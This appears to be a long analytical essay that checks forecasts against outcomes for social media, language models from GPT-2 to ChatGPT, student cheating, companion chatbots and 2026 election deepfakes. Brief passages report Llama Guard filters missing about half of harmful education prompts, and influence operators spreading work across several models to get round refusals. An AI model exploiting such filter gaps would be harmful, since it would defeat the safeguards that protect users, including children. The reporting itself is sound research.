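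The experiments with volunteers also do not test the main part of Haidt's argument, which is that social media changed the lives of whole groups of friends at once. A girl who quits alone still has friends who spend the evening online. The effect on a generation could therefore be larger than the effect of one person quitting, but no study has measured it directly. The recent trend fits Haidt's argument poorly, because the share of American teenagers reporting a major depressive episode fell to about 15% in 2024 even though teenagers did not leave social media in large numbers. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

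Governments have acted before experts agree on the effects of social media. In December 2025 Australia began requiring the largest platforms to keep out children under 16. Researchers can compare Australians just below and just above that age, although children who evade the rule will make any effect harder to detect.

It is also unclear whether social media has done adults more good than harm, partly because people's own choices are conflicting evidence. Bursztyn and colleagues found that American college students would need an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave it. Many used TikTok mainly because others did, so its popularity is weak evidence that it makes them better off.

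The internet as a whole is easier to judge. In a survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), the typical American would have wanted more than $17,000 to give up search engines for a year, and email and online maps were worth thousands more. The internet has probably done more good than harm, unless its political damage is given very heavy weight. Most forecasters in the 1990s expected the internet to do more good than harm, though many also expected it to make the world more democratic.

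## Text generators, from GPT-2 to chatbots

Many of the early forecasts about text generators came from the researchers who were building them, and some of those researchers could also decide when to release them to the public. By contrast, most people who forecast the internet's effects in the 1990s had no say in how it developed.

A text generator runs on a language model, a program that learns from a very large collection of writing to predict the next word in a text. It writes by predicting one word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

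### Nineteen ways to attack

In February 2017, specialists in AI, drones, computer security and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. In the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so their forecasts ran to early 2023. They expected familiar attacks to become cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as imitating a person's voice, and attacks that were better aimed and harder to trace.

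Several of the 19 scenarios relied on machine-written text. Software would study a victim's online profiles and write a fraudulent message in the style of someone the victim knew. Chatbots would win people's trust through long conversations. Voters in swing districts would receive personalized propaganda, and attackers would flood information channels with noise to make accurate information harder to find.

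Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities, so most of their scenarios are warnings. They knew of no documented case of attackers using AI, but they cited a survey in which 62% of people at a computer security conference expected it within 12 months. Few of the text scenarios had happened on any scale by early 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for only three months.

The scenarios for fraud and hacking came true later. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Brundage and colleagues had said such a deception might "eventually" become possible. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre described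 the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, which is the first change the 2018 report predicted.

Brundage and colleagues excluded unintended harms and indirect effects such as mass unemployment, though they called them important and urgent. That was a reasonable limit for a report on security, but it left out two of the most disputed effects of chatbots, cheating at school and emotional dependence, because neither requires an attacker.

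### Why OpenAI held back GPT-2

Three of the 2018 authors, including Jack Clark, also signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. About half of its samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it also made errors such as writing about fires burning under water.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI expected language models to be used for writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, translation and better speech recognition. It feared they would also be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people, produce abusive or fake social media posts, and generate spam and phishing messages. Because of these risks, the company released only a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019, then larger versions over the next nine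 months.

OpenAI's fuller report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), added code completion, poetry, games and answers to medical questions to the list of benefits. It sorted those who might misuse the models by skill, from curious amateurs to groups working for governments. It mentioned education only in passing.

Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing, on a scale of 0 to 10.

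| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last doubling of GPT-2's size raised its credibility score by only 0.19, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had chosen the better samples, as a propagandist would. By 2019, then, anyone willing to do a little editing could produce convincing fake news. If credibility had been the main obstacle, misuse should have followed quickly.

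In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. People had discussed using the model for spam and phishing, but the company had found no instances of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extra training could make the model write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

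GPT-2's slow release probably does little to explain why there were so few signs of misuse, since anyone determined to misuse such a model could have built one. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large.

Delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model gave researchers time. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to use that time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Many researchers objected, and some called the decision a marketing stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. Staged release also only works if nobody leaks the model. When Stability AI tried it in 2022 with the image generator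 Stable Diffusion, the full model leaked within 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. Its detector was right about 95% of the time, but the company estimated that practical use would require 99.9% or better. The difference matters because people write most text. If 10,000 of a million posts were machine-written and the detector was right about 95% of each kind, it would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. More than four in five flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be.

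### Clark's look back

In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) compared the GPT-2 announcement's list of possible misuses with what had happened in the five years since. He wrote that every misuse on the list had occurred, but mostly with much better models that came out far later, and so far with less serious effects than he had expected. He added that the most disruptive use was probably one the list had missed, "low-grade content in response to economic incentives".

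Clark said the errors arose partly because he and his colleagues had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the model. Few organisations have OpenAI's skills, so most misuse came only after tools became as simple as a chat window. He also regretted predicting impersonation without running an experiment on it. Their experiment on fake news articles had provided some evidence for the discussion.

Clark also doubted that holding back models could work for long. He calculated that the cost of training a model like GPT-2 had fallen from $100,000 to $500 in five years, even after he doubled the estimates to be cautious. He had become sceptical of licensing AI developers, though he still wanted governments to monitor the technology's effects. By then he was a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI company that licensing would have affected. He judged the harms to be mild in June 2024, before the rise in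 AI-assisted hacking and most of the lawsuits over chatbots.

### Spam, fake pages and influence campaigns

Low-grade AI-written content arrived within months of ChatGPT's release. In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which pays by the word, closed to submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories in less than three weeks. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 AI-written news sites in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later.

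Graphite, a marketing firm, examined 65,000 English-language articles and estimated that machines were writing about half of new ones by late 2024. Humans had written about 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results, so machine-written articles probably made up a much smaller share of what people read.

In a 2025 study with Columbia University, the security company Barracuda estimated that 51% of spam emails were AI-generated, compared with only 14% of emails that impersonate an executive or colleague to extract money. Brundage and colleagues had expected attacks to become both more numerous and better targeted, but in email, AI spread much faster through bulk messages than through targeted ones.

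They had also predicted floods of worthless content, but expected them to be a deliberate attack on public information. Most people who fill websites with AI articles want advertising money and don't care what readers believe. The best-known forecasts neglected this motive, but at least one group foresaw it. In 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a news generator called GROVER, named advertising revenue and propaganda as the two main reasons for writing fake news.

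OpenAI had predicted covert political campaigns more directly, and since 2024 it has published reports on accounts it has banned for running them. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes comment spam apparently from the Philippines, an employment scam from Cambodia, and influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), criminals and state-linked groups were mostly adding AI to methods they already had.

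The 2026 cases show that much of this work is ordinary. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports about wider covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such operators may use several AI models at different stages, so one company's refusal may not stop them.

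OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also used ChatGPT to write code for automatic logins and to polish their reports. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced bans on accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" in Israel.

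These cases confirm that the predicted misuse exists, but not that it persuades many people. In its first such report, in May 2024, OpenAI rated the reach of the campaigns it had caught on a six-step scale, and none got beyond the second step. OpenAI can study only the campaigns it detects among its own users, however, and a government can avoid detection by running a freely downloadable model that no company monitors. Still, the evidence so far supports Clark's view that the forecasters predicted the right misuse but overestimated its effect.

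### What people ask chatbots for

In September 2025 Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, economists at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke, published *How People Use ChatGPT*, the first large study of ChatGPT messages. Software sorted each message by topic, using up to ten earlier messages for context. The table compares the study's figures with the earliest forecasts of each use for modern language models.

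| Use | Share of messages | Early forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring, how-to advice and health | 28.3% | Only in part, as chatbots and medical questions (2019) |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 28.1% | OpenAI (2019) |
| Looking up information | 21.3% | GPT-3 paper (2020) |
| Programming | 4.2% | OpenAI (2019) |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | A warning about companion chatbots (2021) |

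OpenAI correctly predicted that people would use text generators for writing, although GPT-2 had made it seem that the machine would write from scratch. More than half of the writing messages sent to ChatGPT in 2024–25 asked it to edit, criticise or translate text the user already had. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-2's far larger successor, GPT-3, listed answering questions and improving search results among the model's benefits. Speech recognition also improved, but mainly through models trained on recorded speech.

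The forecasters did worst on everyday advice, the largest category. Tutoring alone made up 10.2% of messages, or more than 260 million a day. OpenAI's 2019 phrase "more capable dialogue agents" leaves out what people would use them for. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a list of dangers by researchers at DeepMind, did mention educational assistants, but mainly to warn about them. A few forecasters foresaw that people would seek everyday advice, but none in this group expected it to rival writing.

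People use ChatGPT mostly outside work. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages 8-fold, bringing the others to 73% of the total. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same title, found that personal conversations made up 55% to 64% of the total in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health was a prominent topic in all four countries, but other uses differed, with many religious questions in Pakistan and much self-reflection in Brazil.

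In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than a billion users, with guidance, writing and information still the leading uses. Making and analysing images and other media was the fastest-growing use and made up 7.8% of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task after six months as at first. Many apparently found uses for ChatGPT by using it, which no forecaster could have observed in 2019.

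These shares understate programming. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's separate coding tool, and counting messages gives a request for a recipe the same weight as one that produces a working program. The shares also don't measure the effect on programmers' jobs.

Different samples can also give very different results for personal topics. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) used conversations from WildChat, which researchers collected by offering a free chatbot to people who agreed to share what they typed. Self-expression, which includes role-play and personal reflection, accounted for 16.7% of the Australian conversations, compared with roughly 2% of messages in OpenAI's study. WildChat users didn't need an account, so they may have been more willing to type things they wouldn't want linked to their names. Neither figure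 is a reliable estimate for the whole population.

### Cheating at school

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published two and a half years before ChatGPT, lists "fraudulent academic essay writing" among possible misuses, alongside spam and phishing, but does not discuss it further. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a workshop on GPT-3, contains one sentence on education, a prediction that the way students write essays will change. Schools were still unprepared when ChatGPT was released. New York City blocked it on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May.

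The cheating has been hard to measure because students hide it. In the United States, Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues surveyed high schools before and after ChatGPT's release. Roughly 60% to 70% of students admitted to some form of recent cheating before the release, and the share did not rise in the following months. Some students may have replaced one method of cheating with another.

*The Guardian* found that proven cases of cheating with AI at British universities rose from 1.6 per 1,000 students in 2022–23 to 5.1 in 2023–24, while ordinary plagiarism fell. Proven cases are a poor guide to how many students cheat. When researchers at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written exam answers for 33 invented students, markers failed to flag 94% of the answers and on average gave them higher grades than real students' work.

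Detection software has not solved the problem. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught only 26% of machine-written text and mislabelled 9% of human-written text, and withdrew it in July. Other safety software may not check for cheating at all. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tested three versions of Llama Guard, a filter for dangerous requests, on education-related prompts based on real incidents. The filters missed about half of the harmful requests, and two of the three filters allowed a plain request for a way to cheat on a maths test.

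Most homework help from chatbots may not be cheating. *Is ChatGPT Massively Used by Students Nowadays?* (2024) surveyed about 395 students and found that nearly 60% used chatbots only for their studies. Usage data can't distinguish asking for an explanation from handing in the chatbot's answer. The forecasters concentrated on essays, but in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, conversations with chatbots about coursework were mostly about science, technology and mathematics.

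An experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey suggests that a tool's effect on learning depends on its design. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some students ordinary access to GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, while they practised mathematics. These students did 48% better in practice than classmates without access, but 17% worse on an exam where GPT-4 was not allowed. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice than the classmates without access, and about as well on the exam.

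A few people foresaw that students would use text generators to cheat, but the risk was neglected. OpenAI had included cheating in its list of possible misuses, yet it released ChatGPT in the middle of a school year without warning teachers or giving them a way to check students' work.

### Chatbots as companions

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had watched people confide in his chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist by turning typed statements into questions. If a user typed "I am unhappy", it might reply "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy?" His secretary had seen him build the program and knew it understood nothing, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

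In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues had seen the same behaviour as an opportunity, and suggested in 1966 that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum thought computers should not replace therapists even if they were able to, because they could not care about a patient.

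Later warnings were closer to the modern product. Sherry Turkle, also at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who grew used to undemanding machines would expect less of one another. DeepMind's 2021 list included a category for harms that arise when users trust a chatbot too much or treat it as human, and it mentioned companions. Brundage and colleagues had expected criminals to use chatbots to win people's trust. OpenAI did not include emotional dependence among the uses of GPT-2 it feared, and the GPT-3 paper concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias. A few people therefore foresaw dependence, one of them more than forty years earlier, but the company whose chatbot became the most popular neglected it.

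Estimates of how many people rely on chatbots in this way depend on the measure. A 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review* ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI, but the ranking was based on posts in online forums, where people discuss unusual experiences more than ordinary ones. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages, though that is still about 50 million a day. The figure leaves out companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters.

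OpenAI published a better guide to the most serious cases in October 2025. It estimated that in a typical week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in their conversations, and that about the same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Each share was about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users. Kong cites a national survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

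Some users have reacted strongly when companies changed their chatbots. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in February 2023, users described something like bereavement. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored access for paying customers within days.

The evidence on whether this attachment does harm is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least for a short time. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, about 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts, though the survey had no comparison group.

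In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and MIT followed nearly a thousand adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier, depended more on the chatbot and socialized less. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

Several families believe that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death. A Belgian man took his own life in 2023 after six weeks of conversations about climate change with a chatbot called Eliza. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after being attached for months to a character on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI, which denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

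*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a study of how people interact with human-like chatbots, suggests why testing can miss the harm these chatbots cause. The study found that single replies were fluent, warm and suitable, and that harm came from the effect of a long series of them on a person's beliefs and attachments. A test that examines one reply at a time would therefore pass every reply.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

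Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. The company, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). In December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bankruptcy is not evidence that the product caused deaths, though the lawsuits were one of the company's difficulties.

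Individual cases cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 would have died by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% change would mean about 700 more or fewer deaths a year, and no study so far is large enough to detect it.

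## Political deepfakes

While OpenAI was deciding whether to release GPT-2, other experts were more worried about fake video and audio. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of someone who posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces on Reddit in late 2017. Sexual images have remained the most common kind of deepfake, but within months of those posts, lawyers, journalists and politicians were asking how the technology would affect elections.

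### The warnings

In July 2018 two American law professors, Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, circulated the most influential early analysis, *Deep Fakes: A Looming Challenge for Privacy, Democracy, and National Security*. They expected some benefits in teaching, in art, and for patients who had lost their voices. Most of the article is about harm, including three ways fakes could damage politics.

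The simplest predicted harm is that voters see a deepfake of a candidate confessing to a crime, believe it and vote accordingly. Chesney and Citron thought timing would matter more than quality. They worried about "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which people make a decision they cannot take back. If a fake is released the night before an election, the victim has no time to disprove it before the polls close.

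The second danger is a loss of trust. People who know that any video might be fake may stop believing the news altogether, even if no particular fake fools them. Aviv Ovadya, a technologist, described this in early 2018 as "reality apathy".

Chesney and Citron called the third danger the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on a genuine recording can say that it is fake, and the excuse becomes more plausible as the public learns more about deepfakes, including from warnings about them.

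The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI included fake videos of national leaders among its scenarios but gave no probabilities. Later warnings were more definite about dates. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, repeated an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said that the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from false AI-generated material. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of 1,490 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war.

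Most of these forecasters expected political deepfakes to come from anonymous troublemakers or hostile governments. Tucker (2023), in *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, instead advised political campaigns to watch both the risks and the opportunities of using generative AI on voters. Campaigns were already experimenting with it. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee responded to Joe Biden's re-election announcement with an advertisement made of AI-generated images, and that June Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated fake pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci.

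### The sceptics of 2023

In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in a Harvard journal, that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They addressed three versions of the fear separately.

Some experts argued that more misinformation from AI would have little effect, because there was already far more misinformation than anyone read. A false story has an effect only if it reaches people, and most people get their news from a few familiar outlets. The people who seek out false stories mostly have strong political commitments or little trust in institutions, and they can already find as many as they want.

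Others feared that AI would make misinformation more convincing. Simon and colleagues pointed out that liars could already edit photographs but seldom bothered to do it well, because a real picture with a false caption worked well enough. Finally, some feared that AI would tailor messages to each voter. The sceptics answered that AI does not give campaigns the personal data they would need or a way to reach voters, and that earlier research had found only small effects from targeted political advertising.

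Research on audiences supports them. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up about 0.15% of the media Americans consumed each day. In a study of Twitter during the 2016 election, Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources.

Averages matter less in a close election, where a small audience could swing the result if it included people who might change their vote or stay at home. About 78,000 votes in three states decided the American presidency in 2016. The heaviest consumers of false stories, however, are among the least likely to switch sides. A stronger reason for doubt is that these studies date from years when hardly anyone could make a convincing fake video, so their finding of little demand for false articles is only indirect evidence about video. Most of them also come from rich democracies with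 many competing news outlets.

### What happened in 2024

Two cases came close to what Chesney and Citron had described. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss buying votes with a journalist. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Slovak media must avoid campaign coverage in the last 48 hours, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost with 18% of the vote to the winner's 23%. The winning party had led most polls that year, and nobody measured how many voters heard the recording or believed it, though many commentators called this the first election that a deepfake had swung.

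In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire Democrats received a call in which an imitation of Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. Biden wasn't on the primary ballot but won easily through write-in votes. The consultant who commissioned the call said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in automated calls, as Tuquero (2024) recounts in *Not the AI election*, a PolitiFact review of the campaign. Sixteen states also passed laws on AI in elections.

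The expected flood of political deepfakes did not follow. The fullest review is by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology". Their study, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in December 2024, covered all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. For each case, they asked whether its maker intended to deceive anybody and, if so, what the same deception would have cost without AI.

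Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan, who was in prison, had used an AI copy of his own voice to address supporters, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI-generated newsreaders to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that an actor, a voice impersonator or a photo editor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI.

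Their study is good evidence that AI was rarely necessary, but weaker evidence about how much AI fakery there was, because *Wired* could list only fakes that somebody had noticed, and a private call or message is much harder to notice than a viral video. The study did not measure whether any of the 78 fakes changed a vote.

Other counts gave similar results. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected about a thousand false claims about the 2024 election and found generative AI in roughly 6% of them. Real footage with misleading edits or captions, often called "cheap fakes", was much more common. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the political and social misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its services during the year's major elections.

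The warnings may have helped to prevent some of the harm they predicted. Fake voices in calls were banned, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. These steps don't explain much of the gap between the predicted and actual harm, though. Other image generators had few such restrictions, and if most deceptions could be made without AI for a few hundred dollars, blocking an AI tool would not have stopped a determined liar.

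### The 2026 midterm advertisements

Two years later, American campaigns openly adopted the technology for the midterms, the congressional elections halfway through a president's term. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-made advertisements throughout the 2026 campaign. The table combines the counts it released in May, September and October with a total that journalists reported after the vote.

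| Count | Advertisements | Spending | From Republican sponsors | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cycle | – | under $50,000 | – | – |
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | – | – |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of advertisements | 69% |
| To October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 81% of advertisements | 73% |
| After the vote | – | $187 million | 90% of advertisements | – |

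The post-election figure is not from one of the project's own releases; Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, credits it to Loreben Tuquero of the journalism institute Poynter. The project's *2026 Elections* page lists a release on October 30, four days before the vote, but it is about government ethics. Deck puts the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which fits the project's estimate for that year. The rise in the Republican share from 81% to 90% may reflect a different way of counting, so the last row is less reliable than the three above it.

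The project's staff searched for advertisements with AI disclaimers, followed news reports, and looked for AI visuals in the advertisements they were already tracking. They call the result an undercount because no federal law requires a disclaimer and good AI footage is hard to spot. Some of the growth since 2024 may come from searching harder, but that could hardly explain a more than two-thousandfold increase.

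The count also includes advertisements that are not deepfakes. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the uses range from replacing stock footage of a handshake to imitating a candidate. An advertisement with a generated handshake adds as much to the total as one with an invented speech.

The fakes that attracted most attention depicted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for senator in Texas. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes a March video by the Republican senators' campaign committee in which an AI-generated Talarico recites his old social media posts. In June a group aligned with President Trump showed Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. An advertisement from his opponent, Ken Paxton, showed him writing in a Bible with a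 crayon and giving a made-up speech about God and gender. Talarico said they were "lying about a candidate".

The March video does not fit the older warnings well. Talarico had written the words and only the performance was fake, so a viewer who took it for a real recording would have been wrong only about the event. The singing parody is closer to a cartoon. Chesney and Citron had worried mostly about fakes whose makers hid their involvement, whereas campaigns and their allies paid to put these videos on television.

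Republicans accounted for 88% of the spending in the October count. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republican voters respond less negatively to AI because their leaders praise it. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had made it seem normal. Democratic operatives were also more worried about privacy and their own jobs, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026).

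By the midterms, at least 29 states restricted AI in campaign advertisements. Texas acted first, in 2019, and its law follows Chesney and Citron's reasoning about timing. KEYT reports that the law makes publishing a deceptive deepfake a crime only within 30 days of an election. Legislators had planned for last-minute deepfakes, but the March and June videos of Talarico were part of an ordinary advertising campaign and appeared months before that period began.

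AI advertisements were still a small part of total ad spending. The project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put the cycle's total at more than $7 billion by late October. Even the post-election figure of $187 million would be less than 3% of that.

### "Didn't sway voters"

Republicans lost heavily in November, and Talarico won. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a story for the broadcaster NPR, Javaid (2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI in advertisements and had a lot left to try. The strategists' own side had paid for the tool and might want to use it again, so they had some reason to blame inexperience rather than the tool.

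Before the vote, however, the Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* reported that the advertisements appeared to be effective, citing strategists and experts. It also mentioned a 2025 study in the *Journal of Creative Communications*, which found that people struggle to identify deepfakes and that fakes affect their opinions. Neither that study nor the election losses measured the advertisements' effect on midterm votes.

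A deepfake's effect on an election is the difference between the result with it and the result without it. Suppose a candidate would have won by five points but wins by three because of deepfakes. Reporters conclude that the deepfakes failed, though they cut the margin by two points. If the candidate would instead have lost by four points without the deepfakes but lost by one with them, the deepfakes would look decisive even though they had backfired.

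Comparing races doesn't isolate the effect of deepfakes, because campaigns attack the opponents they fear. A strong candidate such as Talarico attracts more deepfakes than a hopeless one, so the candidates with the most deepfakes against them might win more often because they were stronger. Midterm voters also usually turn against the president's party, whatever its advertisements look like. In Texas, Democrats accounted for only 27% of Senate advertising spending in early October and 33% later that month. Talarico therefore beat a much larger advertising effort, most of it made without AI as far as anyone knows. His victory is at least as much evidence against the effectiveness of conventional advertisements as against that of deepfakes.

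Research on ordinary advertisements is a better guide to the likely effect of AI ones. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, watching one moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If AI advertisements work about as well as others, they could not have decided the midterms as a whole with less than 3% of the spending. They might have mattered in a very close race or in one for a minor office, where voters know little about the candidates and advertising has larger effects.

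Small effects are also hard to detect. A researcher would need about 39,000 people who saw the advertisement and another 39,000 who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in an evenly divided vote. Campaigns could run such an experiment by randomly choosing which households see the AI version of an online advertisement, but none from the 2026 campaign has yet been published. The strategists are therefore probably right if they mean that AI advertisements did not save the Republican majority, but the stronger claim that the advertisements changed nobody's mind is unproven.

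### Experiments on persuasion

Laboratory studies are better at isolating the effect of a fake, though participants watch it because they have agreed to. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented invented scandals about a politician to a representative sample of Americans. Nearly half believed the deepfake video, but about as many believed the same scandal as audio or a text headline. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found that political messages in general were more believable as video than as text, but barely more persuasive.

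These results support the warnings that fake videos can fool large numbers of viewers, but they also support the sceptics' view that video adds little to older ways of lying, at least in the formats tested up to about 2021. Generated video has improved greatly since then, so repeating the experiment with 2026 software might give a different result.

Tom Dobber and colleagues made a deepfake in which a Dutch Christian Democrat appeared to joke about the crucifixion, and showed it to some of 278 participants. Those who saw it thought less of the politician but no less of his party. Attitudes fell more among the religious voters whom a campaign might have targeted, though the study was too small to estimate that difference well.

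Voters may also punish the campaign that makes a deepfake. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that 95% of likely voters surveyed by the political consultants' trade association called it unacceptable to create a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University found in 2024 that an AI label on an attack advertisement could lower people's opinion of the candidate who ran it. But about three-quarters of the 2026 advertisements carried no label, so many viewers may not have known that the advertisements used AI. Survey answers about what is unacceptable are also a poor guide to how people vote.

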